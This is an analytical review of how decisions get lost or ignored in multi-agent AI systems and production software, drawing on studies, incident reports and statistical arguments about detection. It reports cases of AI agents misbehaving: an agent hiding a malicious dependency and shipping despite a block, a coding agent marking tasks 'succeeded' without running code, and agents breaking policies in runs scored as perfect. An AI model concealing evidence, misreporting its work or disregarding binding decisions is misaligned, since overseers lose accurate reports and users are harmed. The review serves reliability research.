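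The analyst computed the right answer, recorded it and sent it, and the lead received it and replied. Of the six links, execution was the one that failed. In a log of the messages, the exchange would look prompt and complete. The analyst's record was also a problem, because a program that reads only the structured field would treat vpn-gw-1 as the compromised server and leave vpn-gw-2 running.

That field could instead be read as recording which server the lead isolated, in which case vpn-gw-1 is accurate even though the action was wrong. It's also debatable whether the analyst's objection was a decision, since the lead had the authority to choose the target and may have been free to treat the objection as advice.

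There is less doubt about authority in a software-release scenario from the same study, because both agents were required to stop an unsafe release. A security agent asked whether a malicious package was among the software's dependencies. The release agent, which had private instructions to cover up the problem, declined to share the file that would have answered the question. The security agent therefore issued a "BLOCK", but the release agent filed "ship". Shekkizhar and colleagues classify this differently, as "instruction over evidence", because a private instruction overrode what the agents had found. By the definitions used here, it is a clearer example of an unapplied decision than the server case.

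An agent can also fail to pass on a decision. In a customer-service scenario, a legal agent approved a discount subject to conditions, including a 7 percent cap on price rises at renewal. The coordinator received this ruling but never sent it to the agent that maintained the customer database, so the database never recorded the conditions.

A failure classed as "detection without consequence" can come from a wrong decision that the agent did apply. In one case, a platform agent had to settle a disputed sale. It noticed that the buyer's and seller's tracking numbers conflicted and blocked the payout to the seller, as its policy required. But it held the money instead of refunding the buyer, because it had accepted the seller's false claim about the delivery address.

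Shekkizhar and colleagues establish that these failures occur but don't estimate how often. The earlier *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes based on a close analysis of 150 runs. Annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team then published a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) lists how often each MAST mode appears. Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action made up 13.2 percent of failures, and ignoring another agent's input 1.9 percent.

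Agents failed to follow their own reasoning about seven times as often as they visibly ignored another agent's input. Neither figure is a rate of unapplied decisions, because the ignored input might have been information rather than a decision. An annotator may overlook an agent that acknowledges a message and then disregards it. Shekkizhar and colleagues match "detection without consequence" to a third MAST mode, incorrect verification, so even the closest figures don't correspond to that category. The MAST runs also come from older models and frameworks.

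### Memories that load but have no visible effect

Coding agents often carry stored instructions from one session to the next, in a file the developer maintains or in memories the agent writes for itself. The software inserts these into the model's input, where each one should guide the agent's work. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use such agents, and 11 could not tell whether a particular memory had been used, ignored or misapplied. One developer described telling the agent it had broken an instruction, getting an apology and then watching it make the same mistake again.

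MemoSync is their tool for managing these memories. Before each turn of work it shows the developer which memories it will put into the model's input. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation reviews everything the agent did and gives each memory one of four verdicts:

- "shaped": the memory changed what the agent did
- "violated": the agent did not follow it
- "not applicable": nothing in the turn called for it
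- "no visible effect": the audit found no sign of it in the work.

In the paper's worked example, a stored rule requires prices in whole cents. The agent charged a $12.50 order as 12.5 instead of 1250, and the audit marked the rule as violated even though the agent had not mentioned it.

Only the verdict "violated" clearly identifies an instruction that the agent should have applied and did not. "No visible effect" could mean that the agent ignored the memory, or that it would have worked the same way without it. "Shaped" may overstate the memory's influence, since one run's transcript cannot establish that the memory made the difference. The audit also depends on a model's judgment, which can be wrong.

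Zhang, Li and colleagues compared MemoSync with automatic memory and a plain memory file in a study of 132 people, who each worked on two web applications. A language model rated how far the finished code reflected the memories participants wanted applied. Scores averaged about 90 percent or more in all three groups, so disregarded memories were the exception in this setting. Participants mainly struggled to tell which memories had taken effect. On a five-point scale, their estimates were off by an average of 0.42 points with automatic memory, 0.38 with the plain file and 0.19 with MemoSync. The language model's ratings measure how well the code matched the memories, but do not show whether the memories caused the match.

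### Is a disregarded instruction the same fault as broken wiring?

An agent that doesn't act on a "hold" in its input is as bad for the retailer as a payment component that never reads the flag. Unlike the payment component, the model received the instruction and processed it with the rest of its input.

Code that never reads the decisions loses all of them, so one well-chosen test exposes the fault, but a model may follow an instruction most of the time, or only until somebody rewords the prompt. In Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls 73 percent of the time with the safety prompt, 31 percent with the neutral prompt and 16 percent with the prompt that encouraged tool use. Testing can estimate such a rate, but the estimate holds only for that combination of model, prompt and tools.

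This difference also affects the repair. Once a programmer connects the flag to the payment component, later holds reach it. Repeating an instruction, or wording it more firmly, only makes the agent more likely to comply. Weng and colleagues tried both approaches on the weaknesses they had triggered. Changes to the code stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, although only 23 of the fixes were complete. Three other fixes only labelled text as untrusted in the prompt. One removed the problem, one changed nothing, and in the third case the problem had not appeared even without the label.

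Weng and colleagues rank constraints by what can break them. The weakest exist only in the prompt and fail whenever the model errs. Constraints checked by code are stronger, since they fail only if the check has a bug. The strongest give the model no tool that could break the rule. When a model disregards an instruction, the most dependable remedy is usually to enforce it with a stronger kind of constraint, such as a code check that runs before the tool call.

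In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time, but they used a batch tool instead, often after agreeing to the instruction. Removing the tools that let them delegate the work raised compliance from 0 to 75 percent. Much of that rise follows almost by definition, since the models had lost their shortcut. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also now old. An agent that reliably follows one instruction may still disregard another. When told to, the same models kept an audit trail in 97 percent of cases but masked personal data in only 4 percent.

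Code can't take over every decision. It can easily check whether a refund has a hold on it, but not whether an agent has taken a reviewer's criticism into account. Some of Weng and colleagues' fixes remained incomplete because they required a judgment about meaning. In such cases developers can only improve the prompts, train the model further or add another reviewer, and an agent may fail to act on that reviewer's verdict too.

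The two faults also need different treatment because a connection between programs should deliver every message, whereas an agent should disregard some of those it gets. In a simulated car market run by Shekkizhar and colleagues, some buyer agents asked others to hold back their offers so that one of them could get a better price. Several rightly refused, and one called the request bid rigging. Attackers also plant instructions in web pages and files that agents read. A model trained to carry out whatever appears in its input would ignore fewer legitimate decisions, but it would also obey more illegitimate ones. Developers therefore have to specify whose decisions bind the agent, much as XACML separates obligations from advice.

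An agent that seems to ignore an instruction may never have received it, because the serialisation bugs described in the previous section can remove text from a conversation history. A record of the model's exact input would show whether this happened, and is worth checking before rewriting the prompt. MemoSync's list of the memories chosen for each turn serves this purpose. If a rule is missing from the list, the fault is in the step that selects memories, but fixing that step won't help if the rule was listed and the agent broke it anyway.

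## What has happened in deployed systems, and who noticed?

Most of the evidence so far comes from source code, bug reports and test runs. Accounts of systems in daily use are scarcer, but they can show how long a fault lasted and how someone found it. The most detailed is Wu's eight-week study of a personal assistant, from June 2026.

### Twenty-two silent incidents in one assistant

The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026. It exchanges messages with its owner through WhatsApp and Discord, maintains a knowledge base of more than 1,000 notes, and sends scheduled digests written by language models. By the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which are automated tests of rules that the whole system should obey.

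Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June that reached the live system, involved a period of failure in which all automated indicators stayed green, and ended in a full written analysis. From the third incident on, the analysis had to come before any fix. Each analysis separated the trigger, such as a malformed character, from the flaw that spread the failure and from whatever hid it. Wu then grouped the incidents by the mechanism that hid the error.

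| Class | Incidents | Length of silence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | Hours to weeks | An old version of the Bash shell disabled a watchdog's own alarm |
| Mistaken design assumptions | 4 | Days | A component looked for its registry file in three wrong places |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Hours to days | An alert read only "502: Bad Gateway", because three components had each removed part of the cause |
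| Fabrication by a language model | 4 | Hours to days | A model turned error messages into news of a crisis |
| Missed operational steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Up to 60 days | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler |

In the fabrication example, a malformed character made a request fail, and a logging function wrote the error messages into the channel that carried data. The next model, which was supposed to find themes in the owner's notes, received the error messages instead. It wrote about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system delivered this as a routine digest. The failure came from bad input rather than an unapplied decision, since the model's output took full effect.

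### Which incidents were lost decisions?

Wu classifies errors by how they stayed hidden, so no class corresponds exactly to unapplied decisions. The clearest examples come from a nine-hour outage of the gateway, the component that carries messages between the owner and the assistant. One monitor logged a warning but alerted nobody, so its chain stopped after the second link. A quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. The filter was meant to keep alerts from disturbing the owner, but an emergency channel is useless if the filter covers it too. A restart script then reported success without checking whether the gateway worked.

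A governance check could fail because the system had broken a rule, or end in an error because the check's own code had crashed. The errors were recorded, but the function that summarised the results counted only failures, so it reported that every rule held even though a number of checks had crashed.

Another 67 checks had never tested anything. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program therefore executed an empty string, which raises no error, and recorded a pass. This went on for months, until a new check failed to flag a violation introduced deliberately to test it. The same kind of name mismatch can lose a "hold" in the refund system, but here the checks never made a decision that could be lost.

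The component that could not find its registry file also had a companion feature that should have written health scores to the state shared between components, but this feature never ran. If the assistant had already calculated the scores, the chain broke at the third link, because nothing sent them. The calculation may instead have been part of the feature that never ran, in which case the scores never existed. The unit tests passed throughout because their test files used the same incorrect folder layout as the code.

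The job that never ran is a similar case that began with a human decision. Its developers had written it, tested it and entered it in the job registry, but someone still had to remember to add a line to the scheduler. One tool that should have caught the omission searched for only one of two possible warnings. Another displayed a green tick for a rejected change because it did not check whether the scheduler had accepted it. Since the job never started, it also left no log of a failed run.

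Neither the shortest nor the longest silence came from a lost decision, although the shortest looks like it did. In that incident, the agent finished a task and saved a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md, a file name the runtime reserves for control instructions. Once the file contains text, the runtime tells the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgment if nothing needs attention, and the gateway strips this acknowledgment from outgoing messages. For 13 hours the model answered every message with only the acknowledgment, so the owner received nothing. Every component worked as designed, and the model applied an instruction that nobody had meant to give. A proxy now intercepts the agent's attempts to write to that file.

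In the 60-day incident, backups to an external disk kept failing with a permission error because macOS by default denies scheduled jobs full access to the disk. It took weeks to find the cause, and six other explanations were rejected first. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned empty output, which the diagnosis pipeline recorded as normal.

Only a minority of the incidents Wu describes fit the definition of an unapplied decision: the gateway alarms, the crashed checks and perhaps the health scores. The study does not include a count of such incidents.

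### Who found the faults?

A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70 percent of the silent failures. The owner noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu calls the 70 percent figure qualitative and gives no percentages for the other ways of finding faults, apart from unit tests, which found almost none. The low figure for unit tests is largely a selection effect, since a fault that a test caught early never became a silent incident.

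The owner later set aside 30 minutes a week for reading the output, with no coding allowed, and these sessions kept finding more than the automated checks did. Wu also added a language model that reviews the previous day's output. It found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in itself, but a flaw in how it sampled text also made it report a truncation that had not happened.

These results may not carry over to safeguards. A reader can see that a digest is missing or strange, but a refund that should have been held looks like any other refund. Wu's owner may also have been unusually attentive. The study excludes failures that nobody had noticed by the time it ended, so some could have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days.

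Silent failures also took a long time to detect in a larger collection of incidents. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, ICML 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised company reports. In 51 percent of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while its health checks passed. These silent failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

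In one of the company incidents, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index with a new embedding model, which turns text into numerical vectors so that a program can compare meanings. Nobody updated the component that turned users' queries into vectors. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the system still returned the usual number of documents and wrote fluent answers from them. This lasted nine days, until a user complained.

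Paul and Nandy accepted only incidents that had a documented cause and had either visibly affected users or triggered a call to an engineer. Their collection could not include a lost safeguard whose effects nobody saw, so the 51 percent figure is not an estimate of how common silent faults are.

### Checks that arrived after the incident

Partway through the study, Wu and the AI collaborator reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the governance checks already in place could have caught them. The checks could not have fully caught any of the 15, though they could have given a partial early warning of two. They missed 12 because nobody had thought to test for that kind of problem.

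They then judged whether the checks added after each incident would prevent it from happening again, and concluded that they would, at least partly, for 13 of the 15 (87 percent). This figure is the judgment of the people who wrote the checks, not a count of blocked recurrences. A test gives it some support. They deliberately damaged the system in 16 ways, ten of them copied from past incidents, and the checks caught all 16, but only after a first round had exposed gaps and led to more checks.

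Fixing one instance of a fault did not stop it from recurring elsewhere. Two days after a missing import caused trouble in one script, an automated editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Each script hit an error at the point where it should have run new validation code. A fail-open guard caught the error and skipped the validation, and all the tests passed. Because the validation never produced a verdict, this was fail-open behaviour rather than a lost decision. Wu reports that no fault recurred once the team had written a scanner to search the whole code base for it, although the follow-up lasted only weeks.

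### Wrong decisions that took full effect

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps its memory and logs across sessions. The runtime's output gate scores finished responses before delivery and can reject them. On 5 April 2026, a new bug miscalibrated the gate, which then rejected every response, including single-word acknowledgments. The system applied all of these decisions, so the fault was in how the gate scored responses. The failure was easy to see because the logs showed the rejections, and an index that the runtime calculates from signs of trouble, such as repeated rejections, rose from 0 to 80 percent over two cycles. In its log, the agent attributed the rejections to a drifting threshold rather than the content of the responses. The operator found the bug and fixed it.

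Two earlier faults in Springdrift are closer to the subject. In one, in March, the main agent handed five tasks to a coding agent, and four came back marked "succeeded" although the coding agent had run no code. It had written that it would create and run a script but never called the tool to do it. The main agent noticed this by comparing several delegations.

The other fault had the opposite effect, making applied decisions look unapplied. A missing final step left some completed cycles recorded as "pending" with no tokens used, even though their tool calls had gone through. Brady selected these episodes as illustrations from a single installation with one operator, and did not rigorously check the accuracy of the agent's diagnoses.

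The best-known case in Paul and Nandy's collection also involved a wrong decision. One component searched for documents, and a language model wrote answers from them. Rebuilding the index changed how the system scaled its vectors, and 40 percent of the top results became irrelevant. The answers' F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.82 to 0.59. Nobody noticed for eleven days. Every health check passed because each one measured the speed, errors and uptime of a single component. The model received and used the documents the search component chose, so the link between them had not broken.

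A different incident in the collection did involve data lost between components. A Python program sent a confidence threshold of 0.85 to a TypeScript program and got back 0.85000000000000001. According to Paul and Nandy, a strict equality check then failed and silently dropped 23 percent of the results. This explanation is probably incomplete, because standard 64-bit arithmetic stores both numbers as the same value. The program may have compared them as text, for example.

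The collection has no category for unapplied decisions. The nearest is "dead-letter task accumulation", which usually means that undeliverable tasks pile up in a separate queue. It accounts for six of the 150 incidents.

### Uber, Facebook and GPT-5

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At first, the errors were in the decisions themselves. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each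 change discarded the record of her movement.

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second. Afterwards, the design allowed emergency braking only if that would prevent the crash entirely, which it no longer could. The software instead planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

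Uber deliberately broke the fifth link here. The software recognised the emergency, but its design kept it from braking hard. The car's systems reported no failure during the trip, and in a narrow sense there was none. The third link is just as important. Uber made the operator the enforcement point by relying on them to brake in an emergency, yet the software gave them no warning for a full second after it had recognised the danger.

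The car also had Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two sources. Since the Volvo system was off, it made no decision that could go unapplied. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

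The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the restrictions on emergency braking made testing on public roads more dangerous. Uber later phased out the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. Some early reports differ slightly because they used the NTSB's preliminary findings. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) puts the recognition at 1.3 seconds before impact, and the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the system was not designed to alert the driver.

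When fact-checkers or Facebook's own classifiers flag a post, the ranking system should show it to fewer people. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which draws on an internal report, describes a bug that kept the system from doing this properly. Views of accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation rose by as much as 30 percent. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the feed. They could not find the cause at first, and the surge faded and returned several times before they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022.

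The flags existed, so the first two links worked. Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed a software bug but described it only in general terms. The flags may not have reached the ranking system, or the ranking system may have received them but not applied them, so the failure could be anywhere from the third link to the fifth. Facebook still deleted posts that broke the rules outright.

Meta disputed the scale of the problem. The internal report said that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential "integrity risks". In an AFP story carried by The Jakarta Post, *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022), a spokesman replied that the bug affected "only a very small number of views" because most posts are not eligible for demotion. Both statements could be true if the report's figure covers all views that might have included a post the system should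 have demoted, while the spokesman's covers only those that did.

Users were the first to notice a problem with GPT-5. OpenAI launched the model in August 2025 with a router that assigned each prompt to one of four variants and could switch on a slower "thinking" mode, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. Users complained about answer quality. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the "autoswitcher" had broken and been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reported the same statement.

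This was also a fault, but probably not a lost decision. "Out of commission" suggests that the switcher made no choices. In that case, the first link broke and ChatGPT fell back on some default, apparently a weak one. Users would have had the same complaints if the switcher had worked but its choices had never taken effect. Altman also announced changes to the switcher's decision boundary, a fix for wrong choices, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering each query.

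## Why do averages, dashboards and passing tests not reveal it?

The systems in the previous section kept passing their health checks while they failed, and people often found the faults by reading individual outputs. Better charts would have helped in some cases, but every summary leaves out some information, and no alarm threshold can recover it.

### Two runs with the same summary

*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states this limit formally. Let $T$ be the full record of a run and $\Phi(T)$ a summary of it, such as the final answer, the number of calls and the total cost. An auditor who sees only the summary reaches the verdict $A(T) = g(\Phi(T))$, where $g$ is any rule that turns a summary into a verdict.

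**Proposition.** If $\Phi(T) = \Phi(T')$, then $A(T) = A(T')$.

**Proof.** $A(T) = g(\Phi(T)) = g(\Phi(T')) = A(T')$.

If a sound run and a faulty run produce the same summary, an auditor who sees only the summary has to pass both or fail both. This is true whether the auditor is a simple threshold, an anomaly detector or an experienced engineer looking at a dashboard. Suppose a retailer's dashboard shows 10,000 requests, 250 flags, 0 errors and 100 percent uptime. It shows the same figures whether or not the payment component reads the flags.

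Hu and colleagues tested this on model cascades, in which a router tries a small model first and pays for a larger one only when it seems necessary. They injected faults that leave the summary unchanged. In some, the router read an output it had not yet paid for (a hidden read), while in others, calls appeared in the wrong order or an answer came from the wrong cache entry. The table shows what share of the faults each kind of audit detected.

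| What the auditor uses | Faults visible in the event record | Hidden reads missing from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, number of calls and cost | 0% | 0% |
| Event log, with no checks on it | 0% | 0% |
| Event log, with checks on its format | 36% | 0% |
| The same, plus matching of answers to cache entries | 57% | 0% |
| Full ledger, with checks on order, reads and budget | 99.8% | 0% |
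| Full ledger plus counterfactual replay | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Counterfactual replay repeats a routing choice after changing only information that the router should not have. If the choice changes, the router must have used that information. None of the audits raised a false alarm on sound runs.

The zero in the first row follows from the proposition because the researchers chose faults that preserve the summary, so it does not estimate how many real faults a dashboard misses. The effect on conclusions is more informative. Hu and colleagues ranked several routing policies using the corrupted runs, then ranked them again after the audit had rejected those runs. The ranking changed for all five types of fault. A learned router came first in every recomputed ranking, but a different policy came first in four of the five rankings based on the summaries. In a larger set of 2,304 corrupted comparisons,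 accepting the faulty runs changed the conclusion in 784 (34 percent).

Adding more totals to the dashboard helps only a little. An automated search for faulty runs with the same answer and total cost as a fault-free run succeeded from 94 percent of its starting points. It still succeeded from 80 percent when the runs also had to match on calls per service, number of events and depth of the route.

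None of these faults is a dropped decision, which appears in the record without influencing the action. A hidden read is closer to the reverse. The proof still covers dropped decisions that leave the summary unchanged, because it doesn't depend on the type of fault. The detection rates don't carry over in the same way. They also depend on a trustworthy recorder, so a ledger that wrote "hold applied" without checking would pass the audit.

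On 128 mathematics questions, a cascade with a verifier and one without it both got 41 right. The verifier examined 89 of the small model's answers and rejected them all, so those questions went to the large model. The simpler cascade sent the same 89 questions to the large model without checking the answers. The first cascade would therefore have had the same accuracy if it had ignored its verifier and escalated those questions by default.

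### How many graded cases would the retailer need?

When a safeguard stops working, accuracy usually changes at least slightly, but the change may be hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose a system handles 10,000 requests a day and flags 250 refunds for review, of which reviewers would refuse 100 and approve 150. When the flags are applied, the system handles 99 percent of requests correctly. When they aren't, it also pays the 100 bad refunds, and accuracy falls to 98 percent.

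The retailer grades a random sample of 200 requests a day. At 99 percent accuracy, the standard error of one day's figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{200}} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7 percentage points, which is most of the one-point difference. In terms of cases, the sample contains about two errors on an average day with the flags applied and about four without them. But about one day in seven with working flags has four errors or more, and almost one day in four without them has two or fewer.

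To compare two periods properly, the retailer needs enough graded cases in each. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power (the chance of detecting a real difference), the standard approximation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.98 \times 0.02\,]}{(0.99 - 0.98)^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

That is about 12 days of grading before the fault begins and another 12 after it. By then the retailer has paid nearly 1,200 refunds that it should have refused, and the test still has a one in five chance of missing the change. The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, but a holiday season or a new product line could easily move accuracy by a point in either direction.

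If the fault has been there since launch, the team has no earlier period to compare against. They have only ever seen 98 percent accuracy and will reasonably take that as normal. Grading more cases makes the estimate more precise but does not show that accuracy should be 99 percent. The team can get a comparison from an ablation, in which they remove the checker and measure the effect.

The fault also distorts what the team learns from later experiments. If the team improves the checker, accuracy will not change, and the team may conclude that the change was worthless. An automated process could make the same error. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that proposes repairs to an agent and discards any that do not reduce the type of failure they target. If such a loop installed its repairs where the running agent never read them, it would discard even repairs that would have worked.

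### Scoring the decision or the end state

Many evaluations score a component's output without checking what the rest of the system did with it. In *Route Before Response*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how far a component's output and the system's use of it can differ, using 600 customer-service scenarios based on requests to a financial institution. For each request, a system had to choose a service, identify the fund or account involved, and either dispatch the request or stop it. It could stop a request by asking for clarification, deferring it, handing it to a person or rejecting it. A dispatched request counted as exact if the service and the fund or account were both right, and a stopped request counted as exact if the system stopped it in the right way.

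One baseline model received each request along with facts such as whether the customer had permission, but not the rules for when to stop. On 200 cases it chose the right service 94.0 percent of the time, but only 41.0 percent of its paths were exact. It dispatched 96 of the 126 requests it should have stopped. All 200 replies were in a valid format, so a dashboard of service accuracy and format errors would have looked excellent.

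The baseline did not have the rules, so these were wrong decisions rather than unapplied ones. Another of the team's tests comes closer to the fault. In their own system, a model proposes a service and an object, and ordinary code then applies the rules. They ran it on 40 pairs of requests that were identical except for one fact, so one in each pair should go through and the other should stop. They then kept the model's proposals but bypassed the rules. The system dispatched all 40 requests that should have stopped, and the share of exact paths fell from 96.2 to 46.2 percent. Accuracy in identifying the object stayed at 100 percent because the proposals had not changed.

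Scoring only the end result hides earlier errors. In five of the 200 main cases, the team's system proposed the wrong service but correctly stopped the request, so the path counted as exact. A score based on final payments would count the retailer's 150 lost holds on legitimate refunds as successes.

Benchmarks for agents often score the end state. The widely used τ-bench has agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, and checks mainly whether the database ends up correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs by three models and found that between 27 and 78 percent of the reported successes included a violation, such as breaking a policy or misstating it to the customer. Disqualifying these runs changed the ranking of the models. A language model judged the runs, and many of the violations concerned what the agent said rather than a step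 it skipped.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports an even higher figure for the benchmark's successor. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with a perfect score, 48 (83 percent) broke at least one procedural rule. But the most common violation in that model's runs was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which is often harmless. The figure shows how often runs with perfect scores break rules, but gives little indication of how much damage these violations cause.

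### A second route to the answer

A system can lose some of the information passed between its components and still reach the right answer another way. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of activity inside the Linux operating system. The code around the model cut long tool results at a fixed length, which deleted whatever came last. The researchers fixed this defect, then reintroduced it to measure its effect.

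With the defect, a typical run lost the results of 27 tool calls, 40 percent of the agent's total. The agent still named the process responsible in all 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 after the repair. The researchers then reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut removed the culprit from every process listing. They predicted that accuracy would drop, but the agent again succeeded in all 15 runs. The culprit had caused 14 percent of all recorded events, which put it near the top of every table the agent itself compiled.

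The median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68 with the defect, and to 76 with the fields reversed. The number of computations rose from 18 to 32 and 36, respectively. A dashboard that showed only accuracy or how full the model's context window was would not have shown this extra work. In an earlier evaluation of 720 runs, the largest prompt used less than 6 percent of the window, even though the code had cut a third of all tool results.

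Accuracy probably suffers when the agent has no other way to get the evidence. In that earlier evaluation, some faults came from processes that were already running when the recording began. The evidence for these faults was in a field that reached the model in only 4.7 percent of the calls examined, and the agent solved between 0 and 24 of 60 cases. It solved between 40 and 55 of 60 when the faults were in newly started processes, whose evidence usually remained after the cut. Sehgal and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. When they replayed one production recording, the repaired system succeeded in three of six runs and the defective one in none of five, but these are too few runs to settle the question.

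A backup can mask a lost decision just as it masked the agent's lost information. Suppose the customer's bank blocks 90 of the 100 bad refunds each day. Losing the holds then lowers the retailer's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1. Detecting a fall from 99 to 98.9 percent takes about 163,000 graded cases per period, or more than two years at 200 a day. The retailer would depend on the bank's screening without knowing it, and losses would rise tenfold if the bank relaxed its rules.

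### Passing tests

A unit test often replaces neighbouring components with mocks, stand-ins that return fixed answers. The retailer's engineers can confirm that the checker returns "hold" when tested with a mock payment component, and that the payment component pays approved requests when tested with a mock checker. Both tests pass even if nothing connects the real components.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes four software features that passed the full test suite and an automated check of the interface but failed in use. In each case the fault was outside what the mocked tests covered, for instance in the browser or the connection to a language model. One feature produced empty output because a length limit had cut off the model's response. The tests missed this because they never called the real model.

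Coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests run, so it can be high even when the tests don't check the results. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) cites an example by the software researchers Schuler and Zeller in which the tests ran 83 percent of a program's statements but checked none of the results. Similarly, a test that runs the checker counts toward coverage even if it never looks at what happens to the payment.

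Tests can also drop out of the count. Jeon examined a release gate, an automated step that blocks a new software version if its checks find a problem. The gate reported a pass after running neither of the two checks in one group and only six of the eight in another. A database had not been ready, so the missing checks ended in errors. In simplified form, one of the two rules that decided the result was:

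```
results = [c for c in cases if c.produced_result]
violations = [c for c in results if c.failed]
passed = (count(violations) == 0)
```

The first line removes every check that did not run, so if none ran, there are no violations and the gate passes. The other rule failed only on an explicit "false", so it also passed when there was no result. This went on for about two weeks. The only outward sign was that the gate finished in 48 seconds, which could be mistaken for a healthy, fast run.

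Jeon's repair compared the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and treated "unable to determine" as a failure. The next build failed with the same result, six out of eight, that had previously passed. The summary function in Wu's personal assistant had a similar flaw because it counted failed checks but not crashed ones.

The skipped checks never reached a verdict, so the gate did not lose a decision, but the same filtering can hide lost decisions from a metric. Suppose the refund dashboard shows the share of reviewed refunds that reviewers decided correctly. A request whose hold is lost never reaches a reviewer, so it is not counted. If half of the holds are lost, the metric can still be 100 percent. If all of them are lost, the metric has no cases, and the dashboard may show a blank or yesterday's value.

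Jeon also describes a setting that a program stored but did not apply. LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to language models, let users set how long cached entries should last but never used this value when writing to the Redis database, so entries expired after the default 60 seconds. Expiry is normal for a cache, so the fault caused no error and only lowered the share of requests that the cache could answer. Users who did not know what share to expect had no reason to suspect a fault. Jeon searched for such cases and did not record how many systems turned out to be sound, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

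### Skipped checks recorded as passes

A dashboard is only as accurate as the records behind it. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) studied the automated checks on an agent that builds interactive programs. Some of these checks load a finished build in a browser and test how it behaves. If a build seemed unsafe to test, the system skipped most of these browser checks and recorded each skipped check as a pass.

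Across four samples, the system skipped checks on 144 of 895 broken builds (16 percent) but on only 1 of 972 acceptable ones. A check that never runs on 16 percent of broken builds can detect at most 84 percent of them. If more builds became too broken to test, the recorded pass rate of these checks would not fall.

A pass could also come from a check that ran but did not work. One detector meant to find blank screens missed all 90 builds that people had labelled blank. The log shows both wrong decisions like these and skipped checks as "pass", so Xu recommends recording whether each check fired, ran without firing, or did not run.

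Counting how often a check fires does not show whether the system acts on its verdicts, either. One check fired on 174 of 175 broken builds and on all 175 acceptable ones in its sample. By Xu's definition, every acceptable build had been published, so the check had not stopped publication when it fired. That was presumably intentional, because the study was assessing which checks were good enough to enforce. A check that was meant to be enforced, but whose verdicts were never applied, could have produced the same counts.

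Xu's data come from one system over a short period, and the four samples may overlap. The labels "broken" and "acceptable" depend partly on the system's own automated judge, so the exact percentages are less certain than the pattern.

### When does an aggregate reveal the fault?

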